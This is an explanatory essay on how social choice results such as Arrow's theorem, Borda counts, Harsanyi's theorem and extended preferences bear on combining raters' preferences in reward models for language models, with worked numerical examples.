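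The later paper *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) avoids that problem by adding a test to unanimity. There must also be a single probability under which everyone would expect to gain. The option above fails because no value of p gives both people an expected gain. It would pass if the winner gained 3 instead of 1 and the loser still lost 1, because both would expect to gain 1 at p = 0.5.

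In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014), Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong set a stricter test, which requires a judgment to hold under every weighted average of the people's beliefs. The version with the larger prize fails this test, because rater 2 would expect to lose 0.6 at p = 0.9. Checking a unanimous preference with either test requires only finding out whether each person gains, not comparing one person's gain with another's.

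These tests don't detect a mistake that all raters share. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all missed the arithmetic mistake in the page about leasing a car, and preferred that page because it made the car look cheaper, they would agree in both their beliefs and their preference but all be wrong.

One argument for the full Pareto condition is that keeping it respects people's own judgment. If everyone affected wants the same response, a developer who overrules them replaces their opinion about the facts with the developer's own. The argument is strongest when the raters bear the consequences themselves, as the two neighbours would, and weaker when the raters are contractors and the losses fall on someone else.

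There is also a practical argument, which is that the weaker conditions depend on what raters believe, and their picks don't reveal that. Wang and colleagues collected a reason of one or two sentences with each label, and reasons like these could reveal the two raters who expect opposite effects from a policy. But they rarely include probabilities, so a developer would have to ask for those separately to apply the tests. Until then, the developer can't tell which unanimous preferences are spurious. Many comparisons, such as those between a correct calculation and a faulty one, also don't involve a bet.

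The weaker conditions also don't justify the reversals described earlier, which happen whatever the raters believe. A developer who finds that an agreement rests on contradictory beliefs would do better to deliberately remove the constraint based on that agreement and keep the others.

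## How much can be decided without comparing people?

A developer who knows exactly which preferences all raters share still has to score the pairs on which they disagree. The developer can settle those pairs using each rater's own ranking, without comparing one person's gains with another's, but the order of two responses then depends on how raters rank other responses. To avoid this dependence, the developer has to copy one rater's ranking, leave some pairs unranked, or compare gains between people.

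### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his five conditions for such a rule, which apply to a reward model as follows.

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It ranks all the responses consistently, possibly with ties. Any set of scores does this automatically.
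- It meets the Pareto condition.
- Its order for a and b depends only on how each rater ranks a against b. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No rater is a dictator, someone whose every preference the rule follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two raters and at least three responses. Copying Ana's ranking meets the first four, but the theorem implies that any rule meeting those four makes one rater a dictator.

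A special case of Arrow's theorem has a short proof. Suppose there are three raters, and the rule treats all raters and all responses alike. By independence, its order for any pair can then depend only on how many raters prefer each response, so it must handle every 2–1 split in the same way. If the three raters rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, each pair splits 2–1. Siding with the majority puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. Siding with the minority gives the same cycle backwards. The rule must therefore call every 2–1 split a tie. But suppose two raters rank the responses a, b, c and the third ranks them c, a, b. Then a ties with c, and c ties with b, so a must tie with b, although all three raters prefer a to b. Arrow's full theorem is stronger because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that nobody be a dictator.

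### Why private utility scales don't help

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities, which also record how much people care, doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if each person's utilities have their own scale and zero point. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof of the main step. In the car example, Ana's utilities were 10 for a and 6 for b. Dividing them by 4 and subtracting 1.5 gives 1 and 0, and other choices of scale and zero point would give 1,000 and 0, or any two numbers of which the first is larger. A rule that considers only these two responses and is unaffected by such changes can therefore use only the fact that Ana prefers a to b. Her ranking already contained that fact, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

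Adding c does give her utilities more information, because b lies 60 percent of the way from c to a on any scale. But under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule cannot use that fact to rank a and b.

In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel questions one step in this reasoning. Sen's condition requires the collective ranking to stay the same whenever someone's numbers are rescaled. But Ana's numbers could double because somebody halved the unit or because she really became twice as well off, and Nebel points out that a ranking can ignore the first kind of change without ignoring the second. He then assumes that well-being can be added up like lengths, which gives each person's scale a natural zero but still doesn't allow comparisons between people. Under this assumption and an independence condition weaker than Arrow's, some rules satisfy the Pareto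 condition without a dictator. However, none of them treats all people alike, so measuring each person's well-being better doesn't remove the need to compare people.

### Ways out

One option is to stop requiring a complete ranking and rank a above b only when everyone prefers a to b. In the car example, this puts b above c and leaves a unranked. A reward model can't leave a response unranked, because it gives every response a number. Nor can it treat the unranked pairs as ties, since a would then tie with both b and c, and b would have to tie with c even though everyone prefers b to c. Relaxing the demand for consistent ties doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict preferences have to be consistent, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the members of some group get their way whenever they all agree, and each member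 can stop the rule from ranking a response above one that the member prefers.

Raters' preferences might also have a helpful structure. If raters disagreed only about the ideal length of a response, and each liked a response less the further its length was from their ideal in either direction, majority preferences would never form a cycle. But responses differ in many respects at once, and a developer can't choose what raters want.

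Allowing comparisons between people is enough to escape Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing either levels or units of utility allows rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions, such as helping the worst-off person (levels) or adding up utilities (units). A line between good and bad that means the same for everyone is also enough, and is a much smaller step. A rule could then rank responses by how many people fall below the line and let one rater, chosen in advance, break ties. The acceptable-or-not judgments that Chua and colleagues collected could supply such a line, but only if Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "acceptable".

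Pooled training uses none of these approaches. When each response can be given any score and all pairs are compared equally often, it ranks responses by their Borda scores, a method that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### What a third response can change

Suppose three raters rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. With two points for a first place and one for a second, a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so b wins. If the developer had never collected c, a would win by three votes to two.

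Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, separate two demands that this example combines. The first is that removing a response from the list shouldn't change the order of the others, which Arrow assumed without stating. The second is independence itself, which keeps the list fixed and requires that the order of two responses not change when only opinions about other responses do. Borda also violates independence. If c stays on the list but the two raters move it to last place, ranking the responses b, a, c, then a gets 8 points and b gets 7, so a now wins even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

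Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins, puts a first in both versions because a majority prefers a to each of the others. It violates independence in other cases, such as when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Each response then has one win, so all three tie, but without c, a would rank above b.

The effect can be large for a trained reward model. If every rater compares every pair once, the best-fitting scores put b ahead of a by about 0.31. If a and b are the only responses, a leads by 0.41. Suppose a language model is equally likely to produce either response before training. After training with β = 5, it would produce b about 4.6 times as often as a in the first case, and a about 7.6 times as often as b in the second.

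All five raters rank c directly below b, as they might if c were a slightly worse version of b. This leaves the gap between a and b unchanged for raters who prefer a, but puts an extra response between b and a for each rater who prefers b. Enough such versions can overturn almost any majority. If 90 percent of raters prefer a to b, adding nine worse versions of b, each ranked just below it, would put b first.

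Adding exact copies of a response can have the opposite effect. If three copies of b are added to the original three responses, and raters pick at random between copies, response a's shares of wins add up to 3.0 and b's to 2.9. Response a is ahead again because b has gained opponents it beats only half the time. The extra responses cannot reverse a unanimous preference in any of these cases. They affect only the pairs on which raters disagree, which are the pairs the developer wanted a rule for.

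### Making duplicates count less

Language models often give nearly the same answer many times, so the list of responses depends partly on how the developer happened to generate it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no score by more than a chosen small amount. The paper assumes that each rater's utility changes only gradually as a response's features change, and that the data contain the true share of picks for every pair. It proves that the usual Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on scores isn't robust in this sense.

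Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. The training loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two responses, and each response's penalty by its own weight. For example, suppose the possible responses fill a 1-by-1 square and the data contain the responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near copy of the third response at (0.9, 1), the copy gets about 0.395 and the third response falls to 0.025. The first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

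Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust. They also show that its scores follow a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. If the scores are unconstrained, reweighting opponents this way preserves unanimous preferences.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the usual fit, answers about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but answers about art overtook them once the data included extra near copies. Under the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The test used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

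The weights also depend on which responses the embedding places close together. If two of these differ greatly in quality, such as the correct page about leasing a car and the one with the arithmetic mistake, the assumption of gradual change fails. The weighted fit still follows a kind of Borda score, so a new response that resembles nothing else in the data can change the order of two others.

### Does Borda compare people after all?

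A Borda count gives an option the same number of extra points for each step up any rater's ranking. If points measured welfare, this would mean that Ana gains as much from getting an option one place higher in her ranking as Ben does from getting one a place higher in his, which is an interpersonal comparison of units.

Borda uses only rankings, which don't record how much anyone cares. A developer can defend its equal points as a fair way to count votes without assuming anything about how much each person gains. But someone who defends Borda because it picks the response that does the most good has to compare people's gains, and the data contains no evidence for that comparison.

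Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to show that points can track welfare badly. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, although y is plainly better. Peitler and Schlag then add four options that nobody can choose. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. For each of these four children, the gain from y to x is now tiny compared with the gain from dying to y. They conclude that a rule should be able to use such information, and that independence is therefore too strict.

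Rankings of the same six options don't show this. If tied options share points equally, each of the first four children gives x 2.5 more points than y, for a total of 10. The fifth can give y at most 5 more points than x, so the Borda count still picks x.

Peitler and Schlag's own rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the results. In the car example the totals are 1.8 for a, 2.6 for b and 0.6 for c, and multiplying Ana's original numbers by 10 changes none of them. Like Borda, the rule needs no comparison between people as an input, but it treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone. That distance depends on which options are listed. If the developer added a response to which Ana gave a utility of −90, her rescaled preference for a over b would shrink from 0.4 to 0.04, although she felt no differently about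 either.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem through lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking is also indifferent whenever everyone is, the collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

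U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + constant.

If the collective ranking meets the Pareto condition for lotteries, and there is at least one pair of lotteries where everyone prefers the same one, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative and at least one is positive.

Lotteries matter here because a language model draws its answer to a prompt from several possible responses, and training evaluates the model by its average reward. Suppose a reward model scores a at 10, b at 1 and c at 0. It respects the only unanimous preference between single responses in the car example, which is for b over c. But all three raters would also rather have b for certain than an even chance of a or c. The expected utilities of these two options are 6 and 5 for Ana, 10 and 3 for Ben, and 10 and 4 for Chloe. The reward model gives b only 1 and the even chance an average of 5. No weighted sum of the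 raters' utilities with non-negative weights could rank the even chance above b. But raters who compare only single responses never tell the developer about such preferences.

Harsanyi's conclusion also holds approximately when his conditions are only approximately met. The 2025 paper *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that the collective utility stays close to a weighted sum when violations of the Pareto principle are small.

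The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. If Ben and Chloe have equal weights in the car example, b scores above a unless Ana's weight is more than three times theirs. A weight also has no meaning until the scale of the utilities it multiplies is fixed. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so a weight of 1 could give her preferences a lot of influence or almost none, depending on the scale.

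Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Sen's because it concerns a single set of utilities, whereas Arrow's and Sen's conditions restrict how a rule's results for different sets can relate to each other. A developer who kept the same weights for every possible set of utilities would treat a unit on Ana's scale as worth a fixed number of units on Ben's. Nebel reports that Philippe Mongin, who extended the theorem to many sets of utilities, called interpersonal comparability a "surprise effect" of it.

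*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument in AI alignment for combining people's preferences into one utility function. The paper then questions that approach on practical, political and foundational grounds. Even if we accept the argument, it gives us only the form of the function.

### The same result for linear rewards

Linear rewards have a close counterpart that doesn't need lotteries. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the raters' directions and w the learned weights. The condition on directions that Hollender and Kraiczy use is that w·x > 0 whenever vᵢ·x > 0 for every rater i. Suppose there is at least one direction x₀ that all raters favour. Then w meets this condition exactly when

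w = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ,

with no λ negative and at least one positive.

One half of the proof is immediate. If w has this form and every rater favours x, then w·x is a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x). None of these terms is negative and at least one is positive, so w·x is positive.

The other half uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If w is not a non-negative combination of the raters' directions, the lemma gives a direction y with vᵢ·y ≥ 0 for every rater and w·y < 0. No rater objects to y, but some may be indifferent to it. Adding a small enough positive multiple of x₀ to y produces a direction that every rater strictly favours but w still scores below zero, so w reverses a unanimous preference. The remaining case, w = 0, fails because it gives x₀ a score of zero.

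*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, a 2024 paper, proves a parallel equivalence for a social planner's choice rule by a similar argument.

The result also applies to the earlier counterexample, in which 60 percent of raters had direction (1, 1) and 40 percent had direction (−1, 0). Any weight vector (w₁, w₂) equals w₂ times the first direction plus (w₂ − w₁) times the second. The table shows what the weight vectors from earlier sections imply.

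| Source of the weights | Weights | λ for (1, 1) | λ for (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training | (0.27, 0) | 0 | −0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry with unanimity constraints | (0.21, 0.11) | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Bradley–Terry with balanced directions | (0.02, 0.42) | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training gives the smaller group's preferences negative weight. Constraints on the pairs that raters compared reduce this negative weight but don't eliminate it, so training with them still reversed a unanimous preference about new responses. Only training on the balanced data gives both groups positive weight.

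### Having weights and justifying them

Any linear reward that respects every unanimous direction can be written as a weighted sum of people's rewards, but this doesn't mean that the developer compared their gains. Unanimity requires only that no weight be negative, so the developer could put all the weight on Ana or count everyone equally. With more raters than features, different sets of weights can produce the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine how much each rater counts.

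Choosing the sizes of the weights requires a further reason. It could be factual, such as evidence that Ben gains more than Ana loses, or a principle of fairness, such as giving everyone's range from worst to best the same weight. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much is known about the people concerned. Arrow was more doubtful. In an interview that Nebel quotes, he said he would not object to adding utilities "if there's something to add".

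### Weights that nobody chose

Pooled training sets each person's weight anyway, partly through the number of labels they give. The pooled loss adds up every recorded choice, so a rater who labels three times as many comparisons has three times the influence. If Ana picks response a over response b 30 times and Ben picks b over a 10 times, a's learned score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1, although one person prefers each response. People who supply no ratings have no influence.

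Consistency matters too. Suppose the developer has balanced the directions of comparison as Hollender and Kraiczy recommend, and rater i gives nᵢ labels, a share eᵢ of which are random mistakes. Each mistake cancels the pull of one correct label on the direction of the learned weights. That direction is therefore the sum of the raters' directions, each scaled to length 1 and multiplied by

nᵢ(1 − 2eᵢ).

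A rater who mislabels a quarter of the comparisons has half as much influence as one who makes no mistakes. In the example with two groups, if the larger group makes mistakes at this rate, the smaller makes none, and everyone gives the same number of labels, the ratio of their influence changes from 3 to 2 to 3 to 4. The reward weights change from about (0.02, 0.42) to (−0.19, 0.21), so the reward now clearly favours shorter answers, as the smaller group wants. The reward weights would have exactly the same direction if nobody made mistakes but each member of the smaller group gave twice as many labels. In either case both groups still have positive influence, so the reward still follows unanimous preferences.

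One could defend the effect of consistency by arguing that people choose more reliably when they care more. Procaccia and colleagues model each rater as choosing with Bradley–Terry noise, so the size of a rater's reward differences depends on how reliably that rater picks one response over another. This may be a fair measure of how strongly one person holds different preferences, but differences in reliability between people may also reflect attention, experience or how clearly each understood the instructions. To treat reliability as a measure of gain, the developer has to assume that the same odds of picking a response mean the same benefit for everyone, which requires comparing units of benefit between people.

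Pooled comparisons don't reliably reveal even the raters' average lead for one response over another. Suppose one rater picks a over b 99 percent of the time and another does so 40 percent of the time. Their leads for a, measured as the log-odds of picking it, are 4.6 and −0.41, which average 2.1. Together they pick a 69.5 percent of the time, so a model fitted to the pooled data gives a lead of 0.82. Two raters who each picked a 69.5 percent of the time would produce the same data, but their average lead would be 0.82. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no method can reliably recover the average reward of even two raters from pooled comparisons of two responses, however many comparisons it has.

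A developer who knows who gave each label can remove some of these accidents. Dividing each rater's part of the loss by that rater's number of labels stops prolific raters from counting more, and asking raters the same question more than once helps estimate how often each one makes mistakes. Learning a separate reward for each rater and averaging the rewards doesn't correct for differences in consistency if the developer keeps the Bradley–Terry scales. In the last example, it would raise a's lead from 0.82 to 2.1, giving the more consistent rater even more influence.

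Equal influence is also hard to define for linear rewards, because it depends on the embedding's units. Doubling the numbers for length, as described earlier, changes the ratio of the two groups' influence from 3:2 to slightly less than 1:1, measured in the original units. The developer therefore has to choose units before counting people equally.

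## How does a unanimous extended preference differ from a unanimous ordinary one?

When everyone prefers world x to world y, each person has compared only two of their own possible lives. An extended preference can compare different people's lives, so if everyone would rather be Ana in world x than Ben in world y, they agree on an interpersonal comparison. Extended preferences could supply the evidence about people's gains that rankings of responses lack, so several economists and philosophers have tried to derive interpersonal comparisons from them. But people often disagree in their extended preferences, and the ones they share can conflict with what each of them wants for themselves.

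### Preferences about being someone else

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, the philosophers Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe two people choosing between meat and fish in a restaurant. Makena has an ordinary preference for meat, and Laurence has one for fish. But Makena may also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. This is an extended preference, and the two options she compares are extended alternatives.

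An extended alternative, or position for short, is a pair (x, i), where x is a possible world and i is a person in it. The world x includes everything that happens and everything people want, and i specifies whose place one occupies in that world. Makena and Laurence can each eat either dish, which makes four worlds. Each world contains two people, so there are eight positions.

An ordinary preference is an extended preference in which the person stays the same. Makena's ordinary preference for meat is a preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Makena and eating fish, with everything else unchanged. Eight positions form 28 pairs, of which six concern only Makena, six concern only Laurence, and 16 compare one of them with the other.

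Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can have preferences about being Laurence, even if she couldn't possibly be him. They use an example about belief from the philosopher John Perry. Perry is in a supermarket and knows that someone is spilling sugar, but only later realises that he is the one doing it. His new belief is about which person he is, and preferences can be about that too. Makena can have such a preference without forgetting who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that they will stay sick.

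### When one kind of unanimity implies the other

Write (x, i) ≻ₖ (y, j) when person k would rather be i in world x than j in world y. People unanimously prefer x to y in the ordinary sense if

(x, i) ≻ᵢ (y, i) for every person i.

They have a unanimous extended preference for being i in x over being j in y if

(x, i) ≻ₖ (y, j) for every person k.

In a unanimous ordinary preference, each person compares their own position in x with their own position in y, whereas in a unanimous extended preference everyone compares the same two positions, i's in x and j's in y. If i and j are different people, the extended preference amounts to a comparison of levels, since everyone ranks i's position in x above j's position in y.

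Suppose three people all prefer x to y for themselves. Each could also compare being either of the others in x with being that same person in y, which makes nine judgments in total. Ordinary unanimity supplies only three of them. To get the other six, we need everyone to defer to each person's own preferences about that person's life. Harsanyi called this requirement the principle of acceptance. It holds that if person i finds being i in x at least as good as being i in y, everybody else must agree. As stated, this allows others to be indifferent where i has a strict preference, so strict unanimity requires the same deference to strict preferences.

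Harsanyi defended the principle by appealing to consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own preferences define their interests. Greaves and Lederman reply that respecting someone's choices doesn't require sharing them. Quinn can accept that Petra should choose her own dinner and still prefer eating fish as Petra, with her tastes, to eating meat as Petra. Even if everyone did defer to Petra, this would settle only comparisons between Petra's own positions, not whether Petra with her dinner is better off than Quinn with his.

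The reverse inference doesn't require deference. If all the judges prefer being Ana in x to being Ana in y, and Ana is one of them, then she has that preference too. If the same holds for every person's position, everyone prefers x to y in the ordinary sense. But if the judges are a hired panel that doesn't include Ana, their agreement about her position doesn't establish what she wants.

Everyone might prefer being healthy Ana in either world to being gravely ill Ben in either world, but that doesn't show which world Ana or Ben would choose. More comparisons can help show this. If everyone prefers being Ana in x to being Ben in y, and also finds being Ben in y at least as good as being Ana in y, then everyone with consistent preferences prefers being Ana in x to being Ana in y.

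### How the two kinds can conflict

Greaves and Lederman show that ordinary and extended unanimity can contradict each other if people don't defer. Two characters they borrow from the philosopher John Broome can illustrate this. Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Suppose they are the only people in each of two possible worlds.

| World | Olga | Neil |
|---|---|---|
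| w | academic | banker |
| z | more successful banker | more successful academic |

Olga would rather be any academic than any banker, whoever she imagines being, and prefers more success within each career. Neil is the same except that he puts bankers first. Both prefer w for themselves, because in w Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker, while in z their careers are swapped. But both would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, since these two people are bankers and Olga is the more successful one. Both would also rather be Neil in z than Olga in w, since these two people are academics and Neil is the more successful one.

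Suppose we want to rank the four positions by how well off the person in each one is, following both each person's preferences about their own life and all unanimous extended preferences. Then Olga in w is better off than Olga in z, Olga in z is better off than Neil in w, Neil in w is better off than Neil in z, and Neil in z is better off than Olga in w. This is a cycle, so no consistent ranking can respect all four preferences.

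The principle of acceptance would prevent this, because Olga would have to agree that being Neil is better in w than in z. Greaves and Lederman doubt that rationality requires her to agree. Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would want them to go unfulfilled if she had them. She can hold this view while knowing exactly what Neil's life is like.

### Would informed people share the same extended preferences?

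Harsanyi went further than the principle of acceptance and claimed that fully informed and rational people all have the same extended preferences. If so, their shared ranking could serve as the ranking of well-being. If that ranking also covered lotteries over positions, it could supply comparisons of units too, provided that the utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being.

Harsanyi's argument, as Greaves and Lederman reconstruct it, starts from the idea that people's tastes have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi held that they seem to disagree only because the descriptions of the two lives leave out the causes of those tastes, and that everyone would rank the lives the same way once the causes were included.

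Broome objects that these causes also affect the person making the comparison. Olga's upbringing led her to value scholarship, and it also leads her to prefer a scholar's life, tastes and upbringing, taken together, to a banker's. Neil's upbringing leads him to the opposite preference. Adding upbringing to the description of the options doesn't change the people judging them. Harsanyi's argument therefore shows at most that a good enough psychologist could predict everyone's extended preferences, not that they would be the same.

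More information needn't remove the disagreement, because Olga and Neil can know all the same facts and still value different things. A stricter standard of rationality could remove it by counting one person's values as mistaken. But we would then need an account of what is good for people that doesn't depend on their preferences, and extended preferences were supposed to make such an account unnecessary.

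### Accepting only the comparisons that everyone accepts

If people disagree, we need a rule for combining their extended preferences into one ranking of positions. The most cautious is the Strong Pareto Rule, which Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, attribute to a 2012 book by the legal scholar Matthew Adler. Under this rule,

(x, i) is at least as good as (y, j) exactly when every person finds (x, i) at least as good as (y, j).

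The rule leaves two positions unranked if one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of dissenting from a comparison, a group of 100 has no dissenters about 37 percent of the time, and a group of 1,000 only about 0.004 percent of the time. In Greaves and Lederman's example, if a single fully informed and rational person regards education as a curse, the rule can't rank a life with more education as better than an otherwise identical life with less.

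The problem is worse if we count every extended preference that someone could rationally have, not just those that people do have. If rationality requires only consistency, the reverse of any rational ranking is also rational. Every strict preference then has an opposite, so the rule never ranks one position strictly above another.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls the same rule the Pooling Rule and suggests a defence. If facts about well-being are simply what idealised judges would agree on, there may be no fact where they disagree. This defence is plausible for Olga's and Neil's careers, but much less so for comparing someone in severe pain with someone in comfort, where one eccentric judge would be enough to prevent a ranking. Adler also concedes that the rule may leave too much undecided and calls for research on alternatives.

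### The Spinelessness Theorem

Greaves and Lederman prove that many less cautious rules have the same weakness. Their Spinelessness Theorem resembles Arrow's theorem but doesn't require a complete ranking. It applies to any rule that meets the following conditions.

- Every position is at least as good as itself.
- If everyone strictly prefers one position to another, the rule ranks it strictly higher.
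- Being strictly better is transitive, so if p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r.
- The order of two positions depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- People's preferences about some set Z of positions can be sufficiently diverse. For any four positions in Z, each person could have any ranking of them, whatever rankings the others have.
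- The rule treats people alike when it ranks positions in Z.

Under these conditions, everyone has a veto over every pair of positions in Z. If a single person strictly prefers p to q, the rule can't rank q strictly above p, however many others prefer q.

Greaves and Lederman adapt the equal treatment condition to positions. A rule may give extra weight to Annie's opinion about what it is like to be Annie, as long as it gives the same extra weight to Ben's opinion about what it is like to be Ben.

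The proof has three steps. The first starts with a group that gets its way on a single pair, p over q, when everyone else disagrees. Take two other positions, r and s, and suppose that everyone prefers r to p and q to s, but only the group prefers p to q. The rule must rank r above p and q above s, because those preferences are unanimous, and p above q, because the group gets its way on that pair. By transitivity, it must also rank r above s. We assumed nothing about how people outside the group rank r against s, so by independence the group always gets its way on this pair too. Similar arguments cover all the other pairs, so the group is decisive.

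The second step shows that if two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both. Suppose everyone in one group prefers p to q and everyone in the other prefers q to r. The rule then puts p above r, although only the people in both groups need to prefer p to r. Repeating this argument leads to a smallest decisive group. The economist John Weymark proved that there is exactly one such group and that each member has a veto, which makes it an oligarchy like those in Gibbard's result.

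The last step uses equal treatment. If the oligarchy left someone out, swapping that person with a member would produce a second oligarchy, but there can be only one. So everyone belongs to it and has a veto.

The rule may give Annie's opinion extra weight, but under the theorem's conditions other people can still veto what she prefers for herself, if Z contains her positions. If Annie alone could settle even one question about her own life, then by the first step of the proof, she could settle every comparison in Z. By equal treatment, so could Ben, which is impossible when they disagree.

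The theorem allows a rule to rank disputed positions as equally good rather than incomparable. But if a rule did this for every dispute, almost everyone would count as equally well off, and the ties would be inconsistent in the way described earlier for responses. Preferences about lotteries don't help either. Greaves and Lederman apply Sen's result that utilities on private scales add nothing usable if the rule satisfies independence.

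### Giving up independence

Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives. They know of no argument for it that applies to extended preferences. In elections, one argument for independence is that rules without it are open to strategic voting. That concern doesn't arise when the question is how people's preferences determine who is better off, since nobody is casting a vote.

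Adler finds independence more plausible for extended preferences than for elections. He argues that a rule for ranking ordinary outcomes may need further information about how well off each person is. A rule for extended preferences is meant to produce that information, so he doubts that independence excludes anything relevant.

Independence excludes information about how people rank the two positions relative to others. Suppose 100 people rank ten positions. Ninety-nine of them put p directly above q, and the last one puts q first and p tenth. The Strong Pareto Rule leaves p and q unranked. A Borda count puts p ahead, because p gains 99 points over q from the majority and loses only nine from the dissenter. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, also puts p ahead. Without independence, a rule can overrule a single dissenter and still respect every unanimous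 extended preference.

Whether Ana is better off than Ben may then depend on how people rank a third person's position. Greaves and Lederman also have a more specific objection to Borda. If places in a ranking can measure well-being, we could use ordinary preferences directly, treating everyone's first choice as equally good for them, everyone's second choice as equally good, and so on, and we wouldn't need extended preferences. They think a version of the Kemeny rule that uses utilities is more promising, but they don't develop one.

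No such rule can resolve the conflict between Olga and Neil, because any consistent ranking that respects their unanimous extended preferences must go against what at least one of them prefers for their own life.

### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman argue that even if a rule were found, combining extended preferences with the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being would still lead to a trilemma. On this theory, one outcome is better for a person than another exactly when that person prefers it, once we ignore preferences that don't concern the person's own life and correct for false beliefs and inconsistency.

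1. **Require only ordinary information and consistency.** Olga and Neil can then each reject the other's preferences about the other's own life. To avoid the cycle, we must overrule either someone's preferences about their own life, which contradicts the preference-satisfaction theory, or a unanimous extended preference.
2. **Require informed people to accept facts about well-being.** If p is at least as good as q, every rational and informed person must find it at least as good. On the preference-satisfaction theory, what Neil prefers for himself is better for him, so Olga must now agree. This secures the principle of acceptance. But if one rational person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, neither position can be at least as good as the other. Unless rational people rarely disagree about being different people, most comparisons between people disappear.
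3. **Require preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly.** Everyone then has the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi claimed. But we can no longer work out what one person would rationally prefer without considering everyone else. Robert's rational preferences might be different if Sarah didn't exist, even if he doesn't care about her.

The third option is also circular, because on this view preferences are rational if they match the facts about well-being, and those facts are whatever rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics.

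The trilemma is a strong argument against using extended preferences to define well-being. A developer can avoid the circularity by treating them only as evidence of who gains more, which doesn't require claiming that preferences create the facts. But the conflict in the first option remains. If a panel agrees that being Neil is better in z and Neil disagrees, the developer has to decide whose opinion to follow.

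### Asking judges who care about the person

Adler also wants to derive comparisons from extended preferences, but he rejects Harsanyi's method, in which a judge imagines having another person's attributes and tastes. One objection is that this may be impossible. Sue Dean, born in 1980, can't have Cleopatra's date of birth, and perhaps nobody could be born in a different era and still be Sue. Perry's example suggests that Sue could instead think "I am Cleopatra" without thinking that Sue Dean is Cleopatra. Adler replies that Sue, who knows who she is, would be treating Cleopatra's life as fiction, and that people may prefer a tragic story for its drama without thinking the life in it is good for anyone.

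His other objection, which matters more for anyone who wants to use the answers, is that people can prefer a position for reasons unrelated to well-being. Suppose two people have done wrong, and one goes to prison while the other escapes punishment. A judge who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment might prefer being the one in prison, although that person is probably worse off.

Adler therefore bases extended preferences on sympathy, meaning care and concern for a particular person. To compare two outcomes for Ana, a judge asks which one they would want if they cared only about her. This doesn't work for comparing Ana with Ben, since nobody can care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time. For such comparisons, Adler asks the judge directly whether Ana in outcome x is at least as well off as Ben in outcome y.

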